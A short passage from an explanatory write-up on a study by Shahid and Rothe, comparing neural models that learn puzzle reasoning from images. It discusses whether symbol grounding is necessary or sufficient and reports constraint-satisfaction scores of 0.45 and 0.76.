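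Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of generalization. The comparison is evidence that grounding isn't sufficient for the one-step model, although the two models differ in architecture as well as in training objective. The iterative model solved most of the puzzles with unknown digits without naming those digits correctly, which is evidence against grounding being necessary. The study didn't vary isolation or weight sharing, so it doesn't show how either affects reasoning.

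A third model received the correct symbols instead of images and learned only the reasoning. It scored 0.45 on satisfying the constraints, compared with 0.76 for the iterative model trained on images. Shahid and Rothe suggest that uncertain readings during training make the learned reasoning more robust. If so, a developer who trains an isolated encoder before a learned solver may need to train the solver on the encoder's imperfect outputs.
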